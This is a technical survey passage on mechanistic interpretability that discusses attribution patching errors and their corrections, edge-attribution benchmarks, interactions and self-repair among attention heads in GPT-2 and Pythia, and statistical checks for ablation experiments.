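In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the second error by comparing gradient estimates with the results of actually patching single components. The median error for attention heads in Pythia-410M was only 4.1%, but the error was much larger for some important heads. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest effect of the 144 heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th.

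Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35.2% for MLP neurons in Pythia-410M when they patched the input to the activation function, and 4.3% when they patched its output. Changing the output score made less difference. In the last layer, the error for neuron inputs was 40.9% with the probability or its logarithm, 38.9% with the logit difference and 33.3% with the raw logit.

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from the patched component's own activation function. This is almost certainly right for attention heads, since what a head writes doesn't pass through an activation function until it reaches later components. The case is weaker for neurons. A correction based on the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, but the formula they give for it leaves out how strongly the output depends on the neuron,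 so the correction could fail even if the activation function caused all of the error. The gap between 35.2% and 4.3% suggests that the activation function causes a good deal of it.

### Better estimates of single removals

The proposed remedies have two aims that are easy to confuse. Some are meant to predict more accurately what happens when one component is replaced. In the six-head example, a perfect method of this kind would give 0.0042. Others are meant to assign each component a value closer to its share of the joint effect, which is 0.083 in the same example.

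AtP\*, a method from Kramár and colleagues, corrects attribution patching for saturation in the attention softmax. For queries and keys, the vectors whose products give the attention scores, it recomputes the softmax with the replaced vector and uses the gradient only from there on. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together. Suppose a replaced key lowers a position's score advantage from 6 to 0. The position's attention weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.5, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.015. Recomputing the softmax gives the correct change. In Pythia-12B, this step recovered most of the important attention components that plain attribution patching had missed on a factual prompt. AtP\* also includes GradDrop, which addresses a separate problem, cancellation, by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging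 the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

Recomputing the softmax does not help when two keys' positions hold the same value. If changing one key moves attention weight from the first position to the second, the corrected estimate is still 0, which is correct for a single replacement.

Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, which captures how the slope changes along the way:

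$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and a second backward pass computes the product without computing the whole matrix. The correction raised the estimate for the six heads from 0.0025 to 0.0037. For head 4.11, it raised the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404 and the rank from 27th to 12th. The correction can overshoot when the change is too large for one step. On the IOI task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

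It takes less compute to measure a few effects exactly and use them to learn how the gradient estimates tend to go wrong. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) did this in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* and reduced the error in average effects on a factual task by 75 to 79%. They also caution that, with any such method, accurate effects for isolated components don't guarantee that a circuit assembled from those components will work when everything else is replaced together.

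*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation, another attribution technique. The paper compared both methods with activation patching on IOI prompts in eight models and found RelP's estimates more accurate, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

### Averaging the slope along a path

The second group of methods includes integrated gradients, which averages the slope over a path between the corrupted and the clean input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied it to edges, the connections that carry one component's write to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' token embeddings in $m$ proportions and computes the gradient for each blend:

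$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Component $u$ writes the vector $z_u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ on the corrupted prompt. The embeddings of these two prompts are $z$ and $z'$, and $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of component $v$. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) uses only the slope at the clean prompt.

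If the six heads' writes all grow in proportion along the path, $d$ passes through every value from 0 to 6. The average slope of the probability is then 0.083, and the six shares add up to the joint effect. With five sample points, as Hanna and colleagues use, the estimated average slope is 0.058, which is rough but much closer to 0.083 than 0.0025 is.

Averaging gradients also makes it possible to use metrics for which a single gradient doesn't work, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved. At the clean prompt, the divergence and its slope are both 0, so plain EAP would give every edge a score of 0. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as the EAP circuits.

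The term "integrated gradients" can mislead, because the result depends on what changes along the path. If only one head's write changes while the others stay at their clean values, the average slope converges on that head's removal effect, here 0.0042. Zhang and Wang use this version to check accuracy, but it takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. EAP-IG changes everything at once, so each score includes interactions among the components.

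Much of a straight path can still lie in flat regions. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the gradient for one edge in the IOI task was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. With five sample points, some fall in those regions and add little to the estimate. Their method picks each step of the path by following the gradient that brings the model's output closest to its output on the corrupted prompt. This improved the faithfulness of the circuits by up to 17.7% in GPT-2 models.

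Flat stretches don't make an exact average wrong, because the output isn't changing there. Part of the gain may therefore come from better sampling and part from using a different path. EAP-GP also multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the write, as one would on a straight path. Its path is curved, so each gradient would have to be multiplied by its own small step. Without this, the scores may not add up to the joint effect.

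### Changing the backward pass

Edin and colleagues leave the path alone and alter how gradients flow back through the network. Their method, called GIM (gradient interaction modifications), makes three changes:

- **Temperature.** They recompute the attention softmax at a temperature of 2 in the backward pass, which flattens the weights. With scores of 6, 6 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, this raises the third position's weight from 0.001 to 0.024. The gradient on each of the first two scores grows from 0.0006 to 0.012, leaving aside a constant factor from the temperature itself.
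- **Frozen normalisation.** They hold the normalisation's scale constant, which in the earlier example means counting a loss of 0.071 instead of 0.038.
- **Halved products.** They halve the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same state are multiplied. If the state is 3 and the query and key are 4 and 5 times the state, their product is 180. Setting the state to zero costs 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the full effect once through the query and again through the key.

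The third change corrects overcounting rather than saturation. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that it is also crude, because if what a head writes affects only the query, the original gradient was already correct and halving it introduces an error.

To test the temperature change, they compared its estimates with the effect of ablating the two largest attention scores together in LLaMA-3.2 1B. The estimates were closer to this joint effect than ordinary gradients were. The pairs of scores came from cases they had already selected for redundancy.

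The temperature change may contribute little to GIM's overall performance. Edin and colleagues removed each modification in turn on the related task of scoring how important each input token is. For Gemma-2 2B on yes/no questions, the full method scored 0.59 on a measure of how much the output changes when the top-ranked tokens are replaced. It scored 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without frozen normalisation, and 0.09 without halving. Removing the temperature change also made the least difference in most other combinations.

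### Benchmark scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether edge scores lead to good circuits. It builds circuits of increasing size from the top-ranked edges, gives all other edges their values from another prompt, and measures what fraction of the model's logit difference remains. It then summarizes the curve of this fraction against circuit size with two scores, CPR and CMD. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit made only of helpful edges can outperform the full model. CMD is the average distance between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

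Edin and colleagues report an average CPR of 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP across all the settings they tested. On CMD, GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07, with EAP at 0.08. They consider CMD flawed because it penalises a method for correctly finding edges that work against the answer. However, GIM's CPR above 2 means its circuits on average more than double the full model's logit difference, so they don't closely imitate the model.

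Zhang and Wang later ran their second-order correction, with five steps, on six of the same model-task combinations. The table below shows averages over those six. The GIM row uses Edin and colleagues' figures, and the other rows use Zhang and Wang's.

| Method | Effect it estimates | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | single replacement, from one slope | 1.08 | 0.052 |
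| EAP-IG | all components moving together | 1.85 | 0.049 |
| Second-order, five steps | single replacement | 1.90 | 0.032 |
| GIM | several attention scores changing together | 2.53 | 0.043 |

GIM finds the circuits that most favour the right answer, and the second-order method finds those closest to the full model. On the IOI task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Edin and colleagues report a CMD of 0.49 for exact single-edge patching, while the second-order method, which approximates the same quantity, scores 0.018. An approximation shouldn't beat its target by that much, so these results don't show that estimating single effects accurately is the key to a low CMD. Differences in how the two groups ran the benchmark probably matter as well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses the benchmark, with *RelP*-style gradients in Llama 3.1 models, but reports only CMD.

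The two aims conflict when methods are judged against single-head patching. On this test, Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, GIM's error for the five most important heads was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. In a separate 20-prompt comparison on Pythia-410M, however, GIM lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. A method that correctly reported 0.083 for each of the six heads would also fail the single-head test, because patching one head at a time gives 0.0042. Edin and colleagues say that the right quantity depends on the causal question. GIM is based on the assumption that a change always affects all the interacting attention scores.

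### More than one exact split

More precise gradients don't always lead to better circuits. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for the edges that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct uses to answer individual astronomy questions. EAP-IG's circuits needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the total, to beat randomly chosen ones, and adding integration steps didn't help. Wu and Barez attribute this to noisy gradients and to combined effects that no refinement of single-edge scores can capture. By generating many candidate circuits and testing each as a whole, they found some with only 1.3% of the edges that recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a multiple-choice question.

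Even with perfect gradients, the division of credit depends on the path. Suppose one head writes 1, another writes 2, and the reader's output equals their sum up to a ceiling of 1. On a straight path, both writes grow in proportion and have reached 1/3 and 2/3 when the output hits the ceiling, so the heads get 1/3 and 2/3 of the credit. If both writes instead grow at the same speed, each has reached 1/2 at the ceiling, and the heads get equal credit. If the first head's write is added in full before the second's, the first head gets all the credit. Each calculation is exact and each set of shares adds up to 1, but nothing in the model determines which path to use.

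## Why do single-head effects not add up to the joint effect?

Exact ablations avoid the errors of gradient estimates, but the effects of removing heads one at a time often don't sum to the effect of removing them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived an exact expression for the difference, starting from four runs of the model.

### One head and the rest of the model

A head's write can come from the clean prompt $a$ or the corrupted prompt $a'$. So can everything that reaches the later layers by a route around that head. Combining these options gives four runs:

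- $Y(a)$: the head and the rest are both clean.
- $Y(a,\,h \leftarrow a')$: only the head is corrupted.
- $Y(a',\,h \leftarrow a)$: only the head is clean.
- $Y(a')$: both are corrupted.

The later layers respond normally in all four. The removal effect compares the first two, where the rest is clean, and the restoration effect compares the last two, where it is corrupted. The removal effect minus the restoration effect is the head's interaction with the rest of the model:

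$$I_h = \underbrace{\left[Y(a) - Y(a,\,h \leftarrow a')\right]}_{\text{removal effect}} - \underbrace{\left[Y(a',\,h \leftarrow a) - Y(a')\right]}_{\text{restoration effect}}$$

So in any model, a removal effect equals the restoration effect plus $I_h$ by definition. The open question is how large $I_h$ is in practice.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair used the same template with three unrelated names. The table shows six of the heads, including a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to.

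| Head | Role | Restoration effect | Interaction with the rest | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | primary name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | primary name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | primary name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

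For head 9.9, the interaction cancels 89% of the restoration effect. For head 9.6, it more than cancels the effect, so removing this primary name mover improves the model's performance on the task on average. Only the two negative name movers have lower removal effects, so a researcher who ranked heads by removal alone would group 9.6 with them. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 have the two largest removal effects in the model, and almost all of each comes from the interaction.

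The same four scores can also be used to split the total difference between the prompts, $Y(a) - Y(a')$, into three parts: the head's restoration effect, the effect of restoring everything except the head, and $I_h$. The head's removal effect is its restoration effect plus $I_h$. The removal effect of the rest of the model also includes $I_h$, so adding the two removal effects counts $I_h$ twice.

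### When the interaction is zero

Let $\Psi(z)$ be the output score as a function of the residual stream $z$ that the head writes to. Switching the head's write from corrupted to clean moves $z$ by a vector $\delta_h$, and switching the rest moves it by $\delta_r$. The four runs therefore put $z$ at the four corners of a parallelogram. The restoration effect is the change in score along one $\delta_h$ side and the removal effect is the change along the opposite side. These can differ only if the slope in the direction $\delta_h$ changes on the way across, which is what curvature means. Integrating over the parallelogram gives

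$$I_h = \delta_h^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_r, \qquad |I_h| \le \|\delta_h\|\,\|\delta_r\|\,\max_{z}\|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives averaged over the parallelogram. In words, the interaction can be no larger than the distance the head's write moves, times the distance the rest moves, times the sharpest curvature anywhere between the four runs.

We can check this with the made-up component that squares the sum of two writes, 1 and 2. Its second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the interaction is $1 \times 2 \times 2 = 4$, which equals the leftover that belonged to neither head.

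Vaidyanathan and colleagues give two conditions under which the interaction is zero. The first is that the change of prompt leaves either the head's write or the rest of the stream unchanged. The second is that the effects of changing each one add. Linear models meet the second condition, as do some nonlinear ones, such as a model in which one nonlinear neuron reads only the head's write and another reads only the rest of the stream.

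A zero interaction doesn't prove that either condition holds. For the earlier reader that outputs 1 when at least five of ten heads are present, $I_h$ is 0 for every head even though the reader is far from linear. In a smoothed version of that reader, the curvature is positive below the threshold and negative above it, and the two cancel in the average.

Because of the distance terms in the bound, the choice of corrupted prompt matters a great deal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by removal effect and by restoration effect. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task, where the prompts differ by one word. On IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 with the unrelated names. This would explain why Vig and colleagues saw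 little difference between the two effects in 2020, since their prompts differed by a single pronoun.

The two rankings agree when the prompts are very similar, but comparing such prompts can miss heads that help to detect a repeated name, because a sentence with the names swapped still contains one. All four of the circuit's induction heads fall outside the top 26 by removal effect when the names are swapped, although one of them (5.5) ranks second when the names are unrelated.

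Interactions are rare in some of the models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the right circuit is known in advance. It stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, which keeps most effects separate. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions below 0.00001 for every component and prompt pair. A method can therefore do well on most of these programs without being tested on the interactions that are common in trained models.

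### A term for every group of heads

The second part of the derivation concerns several heads removed together. Write $R(S)$ for the joint removal effect of a set $S$ and $R(h)$ for the removal effect of one head. Then

$$R(S) = \sum_{h \in S} R(h) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \ge 2} J(T)$$

Each group $T$ of two or more heads in $S$ has one term, $J(T)$. For a pair, it is the pair's joint effect minus the two single effects. For a larger group, it is the group's joint effect minus its heads' single effects and the terms of all the smaller groups inside it.

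Larger groups of heads can matter even when no pair does. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce the right answer. Removing one or two of them changes nothing, so every single-head effect and every pair term is 0, and an experimenter who tested every pair would find no effect. Removing all three has an effect of 1, which belongs entirely to the term for the trio.

The IOI circuit has 26 heads and therefore 67,108,837 group terms, one for each set of two or more heads. Nobody can measure them all, but we can compute their sum from the 26 single-head ablations and one joint ablation. The single-head removal effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report sum to 5.66. Removing all 26 heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, so the group terms sum to −0.91.

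That looks almost additive, but much of the agreement comes from large terms cancelling. The 36 negative pair terms between the S-inhibition heads and the earlier heads that supply their information sum to −3.49. The eight terms that pair an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover are all positive and sum to 2.62.

Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when checking whether their circuit was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. Removing random sets of heads or whole functional classes gave similar results in both. But a search that added heads one at a time to maximise the disagreement found sets for which the results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, so a researcher would have been unlikely to think of them.

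MLP blocks can also have joint effects that differ from the sum of their separate effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed two early MLP blocks from GPT-2 small on a task where it has to complete a date range with a later year. Removing one block reduced performance by 0.37 and removing the other reduced it by 0.52, but removing both reduced it by 1.11, more than the sum of 0.89. For other pairs of early MLPs on the same task, the joint effect was smaller than the sum.

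### The two kinds of interaction have different signs

$I_h$ measures how one head interacts with the rest of the model, while $J(A, B)$ measures how two particular heads interact. A positive $I_h$ means that the head's write adds more to the score when the rest of the model is in its normal state. A positive $J(A, B)$ means that removing $A$ lowers the score more when $B$ is already missing.

In a model with only two heads, $I_A$ and $J(A, B)$ are the same quantity with opposite signs. For the two-head OR gate, $I_A = -1$ and $J(A, B) = +1$.

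With more heads, $I_h$ is minus the sum of the terms for every group that contains $h$, provided the heads all write in parallel and nothing else changes between the prompts. This combines the head's interactions with all the other heads into one number, so $I_h$ can't be used to identify any one of them. In a transformer, later heads' outputs also depend on earlier heads, and the prompts change the embeddings and MLP writes too, so even this equality isn't exact.

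The pooled number can hide how a head interacts with individual heads. Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have a positive interaction with the rest of the model, but their pair terms with the S-inhibition head 8.6 are −0.503 and +0.630, respectively. Head 8.6 passes on the information that 5.5 supplies, so 5.5 contributes less when 8.6 is removed. Removing 8.6 halves the harm that 10.7 does, from −1.25 to −0.62.

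A positive pair term can come from redundancy, but it does not prove that the heads are redundant. In the second case, nothing is redundant, and the term is positive only because a harmful head becomes less harmful.

### The discovery of self-repair

Wang and colleagues first noticed the problem by accident in 2022, when they removed all three primary name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies. They expected the behaviour to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads that affect the output directly and found the eight backup name movers. They guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would reward a model for working without them.

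In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers while a model recalled facts and found that another attention layer compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. This happened even in language models trained without dropout, which weakens the explanation that dropout causes the compensation. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the leading token. If the removed layer was supporting that token, those MLPs may lower its score less, which also makes the effect of the removal look smaller.

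In 2024, Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They removed each head of Pythia-1B in turn across a million tokens of the model's training data, and ran similar tests in other model families. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. If removing a useful head lowers the logit by more than the head's direct effect, the value is negative, which they treat as damage to later components.

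Self-repair compares a head's direct effect with its removal effect in the same clean run, whereas $I_h$ compares the effect of the head's full write in two different runs. Both can reveal a head whose removal effect is misleadingly small. For reader B, $I_h$ is negative even though the other heads' writes do not change.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score. They concluded that no simple rule, such as a fixed percentage, would describe self-repair.

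Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation. In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no later head or MLP could have responded to their removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and over the tokens where the head matters most. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and they advise treating the figure as rough. In places they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, but the two are the same only if the repair is complete.

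They traced another part of the repair to MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes and cancel less once the head is removed. A few neurons often did a large share of the repair on a given token, but they were not always the same neurons. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest how a model could behave like this without having learned to repair itself. If each layer improves on the previous layers' prediction, several heads may be able to do the same job, and whichever acts first leaves less for the others to do. To support this idea, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the state that the primary ones normally read, and the backups began moving names. They also acknowledge, as evidence against the idea, that some kinds of head, including induction heads,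 don't seem to be repaired.

### Which heads make up for the primary name movers?

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the IOI circuit to look for heads whose effect grows after the primary heads are removed. They ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero and used a single sentence template, on which the intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single removal effects | Joint removal effect |
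|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the heads' effects almost add up. Nearly all of the interaction appears when both groups are removed. Removing the groups separately lowers the logit difference by 0.28 and 0.30, but removing them together lowers it by 1.30, which still leaves about half of it.

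When Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads, heads without the "backup" label supplied slightly more than half of the compensation. In the normal model, the direct effect on the logit difference was 2.52 for the primary heads, 0.57 for the backups, and −0.77 for the other 133 heads together. After the removal, the backups' direct effect rose by 1.11 to 1.68, and that of the other heads rose by 1.17 to 0.39.

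The backups' response still affects the logit difference, which fell by a further 0.57 when Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads but held the backups' outputs at their normal values. The response was also gradual. As they scaled the primary heads' outputs down to zero in four equal steps, the length of the backups' outputs rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and finally 15%.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues complicate the account of which backups do this. Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads using a cutoff they called arbitrary, and described four of them as closely resembling name movers. Three of these four are the backups mentioned earlier whose removal effects barely change when the primary heads are missing, even though their resemblance to name movers would seem to make them the most likely substitutes. The fourth, 10.6, gains 0.10.

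The largest changes are in heads 10.2 and 11.2, two backups that look less like name movers. Head 10.2 copies both names, and head 11.2 normally favours the wrong name. Removing the primary heads changes head 11.2's removal effect from −0.36 to +0.24. The three unresponsive heads do interact negatively with the rest of the model, by −0.10 to −0.37, so their writes contribute less in a normal run. Most of that reduction must come from something other than the three primary heads.

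The two 2026 papers measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Gong and colleagues report the combined direct effects of all eight backups after setting heads to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the effect of removing each head separately, by replacing its write with one from another prompt. A few strongly responding heads could account for most of a group's gain. A head can also write more towards the answer without its removal effect growing, if later components offset the change.

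When the primary heads are missing, the removal effect of the negative name mover 10.7 goes from −1.25 to +0.27, a larger shift than in any of the eight backups. This head normally pushes against the name that the primary heads promote, but it stops doing so without them, which accounts for some of the apparent repair.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues more generally that the opposition is already present in the undamaged model, where some heads act as counterweights to others. On IOI, all seven heads that fit the paper's rule relating an ablation's size to the response were counterweights. On this view, the term "self-repair" is misleading, because removing a head also removes the reason for its counterweight to act.

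Both processes can happen in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more were removed, the net response of the backup heads grew, while copy suppression, in which heads push down tokens that earlier heads have promoted, fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backups did not produce the same backup response, so the signal that triggers it must travel at least partly by other routes.

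### Removing more heads can do less damage

The effect of removing every head is even harder to reconcile with each head having a fixed share. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger removal did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the result.

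Removing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44. If the heads inside and outside the circuit had separate, fixed effects, removing both groups would lower it by 6.19. The interaction between the groups, about −2.52, accounts for the gap between this sum and the actual joint effect.

The heads outside the circuit evidently play different roles depending on whether the circuit is intact. They add 1.44 to the logit difference when it is intact, but subtract 1.08 when it is missing, which pushes the model towards the wrong name. A single value for the group therefore can't describe its effect in both cases.

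This result also depends on what replaces each removed head's output. Here the replacement is what the head would have written for a sentence with three unrelated names, so removing a head both takes useful information away from the later layers and gives them misleading information. Setting the same heads' outputs to zero could give different totals.

### A 14-fold gap in small models

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the toy task of sorting lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Each model had four layers, with four heads and an MLP per layer, making 20 components. Ye used the name Gradient Bloats for components that ranked much higher by gradient size than by the damage their removal caused.

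Removing these components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results.

The calculation divides 43.8 by the average effect of removing one component, but if effects are additive, the effect of removing a group is the sum of the single effects. If a model lost 3 points when any one of ten components was removed, and these effects were additive, it would lose 30 points when all ten were removed. The calculation would then give a ratio of 10 even though the components don't interact.

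Ye doesn't give the number of components in each joint removal, but other results in the paper help estimate it. Across the ten trained sorting models, 35 attention heads met the definition, or 3.5 per model. If each joint removal involved that many, the single effects would sum to about 11 points, and the joint effect would be about four times as large. In a separate test, removing the top two Bloats lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, so the joint removals that lowered it by 43.8 points probably involved more than two components. Even if they involved only two, the joint effect would be 7 times the sum of the single effects. The effects would be additive only if the joint removals involved 14 of the model's 20 components, so the interaction is very likely positive on average.

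The individual models differ widely, however. In one, single removals raised accuracy by 0.5 points on average, while the joint removal reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, single removals lowered accuracy by 9 points each and the joint removal lowered it by 14, which is less than the effect of two single removals added together.

Ye concludes that the Bloats form a redundant circuit in which components compensate for one another. The data fit that explanation but don't establish it. The definition selects components partly for their low single effects, which makes a large ratio more likely. The score also counts an answer as right only if the whole sorted list is correct, and an all-or-nothing score can make additive losses look like redundancy, as it did with reader A. Repeating the ablations with logit differences for each number in the list would help separate redundancy from the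 effect of the scoring rule.

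## How can researchers tell that many heads share a cause?

When removing any one head changes almost nothing, the heads may share the cause or be irrelevant, or the measurement may have failed. Five tests can usually distinguish these cases: changing the state itself, checking the code and the score, comparing removal with restoration, removing heads cumulatively, and separating the heads' writes from the MLPs'. The order matters because a failure in an early test can make the later ones meaningless.

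### Changing the state

A researcher first replaces the state with its value from another prompt, or deletes one direction from it. If the behaviour stays the same, that state has no effect to credit to the heads, though the relevant information may be at another position. If the behaviour changes, some set of components must have written the part of the state that mattered. An equally large change in a random direction is a useful control, because some models fail after any large change.

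An intervention can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention that pushed the state out of its usual range could activate them. The distance between the altered state and natural ones poorly predicted which successes depended on a planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task with one method that finds a direction by optimisation. Replacing the whole vector with one from a real prompt is therefore a safer first test than using an optimised direction.

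### Checking the code and the score

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited existing ablation code for GPT-2 small and found that it did not remove single heads. Each of the 12 heads in a layer passes 64 numbers to the output matrix. The code set 64 numbers to zero after this matrix, where every number already mixed all 12 heads. Correct code sets a head's 64 numbers to zero before the matrix.

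On a copying task, the two versions' effects had a correlation of 0.057 across the 144 heads, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. This mistake can make a concentrated cause look distributed, because each "head" removal deletes a slice of what every head in that layer writes. Huang's corrected code includes automatic tests to check that it zeroes only the chosen head's numbers and that the original output returns when the ablation is switched off. Removing a whole layer, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, is another quick way to check that the code has an effect.

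The score must also be able to change when heads are ablated. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy and every head would look irrelevant. It got 99.5% right on the copying task, where it had to complete a repeated list of four words. Accuracy can fall from there, but it would stay the same if the damage left the top answer unchanged.

The log-probability of the right answer had room to fall on both tasks. On copying, it averaged −0.83, or a probability of about 44%, even though the model almost always ranked the right word first. On addition, it averaged −7.44, or about 0.06%. Because the model can't add, a change from that level is measurable but reveals little about how addition works.

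### How many prompts a small effect needs

As with reader A, a small effect needs many prompts to stand out from random variation. If the removal effect has a mean of $\delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across prompts, the number needed to put the mean $k$ standard errors above zero is:

$$n = \left(\frac{k\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If a head has an average effect of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, it takes $(3/0.02)^2$, or 22,500, prompts for the effect to reach three standard errors. Removing fifty such heads together has an effect of 1 if their effects are additive. If the joint effect is no noisier than a single head's effect, nine prompts are enough.

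The estimate of nine prompts is optimistic. If the fifty effects vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation of about 7.1, and the joint test needs 450 prompts. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 50 and the joint test again needs 22,500 prompts, though it still replaces fifty separate tests. Nine prompts are also too few to estimate the standard deviation well.

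Three standard errors is a reasonable threshold when testing many heads. Among 144 heads with no effect, on average about seven would exceed two standard errors in either direction by chance, but fewer than one would exceed three.

Many experiments use far fewer prompts. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 100 pairs per setting, and going from 50 to 100 pairs changed its peak effects by a median of only 0.010. So 100 pairs are enough to measure the large effects of replacing parts of the state. For the head above, though, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.1, which is five times the head's effect.

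Ranking heads can take even more data. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) proves how many independent prompt pairs are enough to correctly identify the top heads by direct effect. Suppose the noise is again 1 and the lowest-ranked of these top heads has an effect 0.02 larger than the next head's. For the 384 heads of Pythia-410M, the paper's formula gives about 193,000 pairs at 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer may be enough, but the exact order of heads with small effects is rarely worth interpreting.

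To show that a head is irrelevant, researchers need the whole confidence interval for its effect to lie within a margin too small to matter. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, applied such a rule to ablations in image-recognition models, with a margin of 0.10 percentage points. When many heads may share a cause, the margin has to be much smaller than the joint effect of interest, because fifty heads with effects of up to 0.1 points each could add up to 5 points.

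### Comparing removal with restoration

As with the toy readers, a restoration effect much larger than the removal effect suggests redundancy, and the reverse suggests that the head needs partners. Small, similar effects suggest additive shares. If both effects are zero, researchers must test heads in groups to tell an irrelevant head from one that has an effect only when enough heads are changed together.

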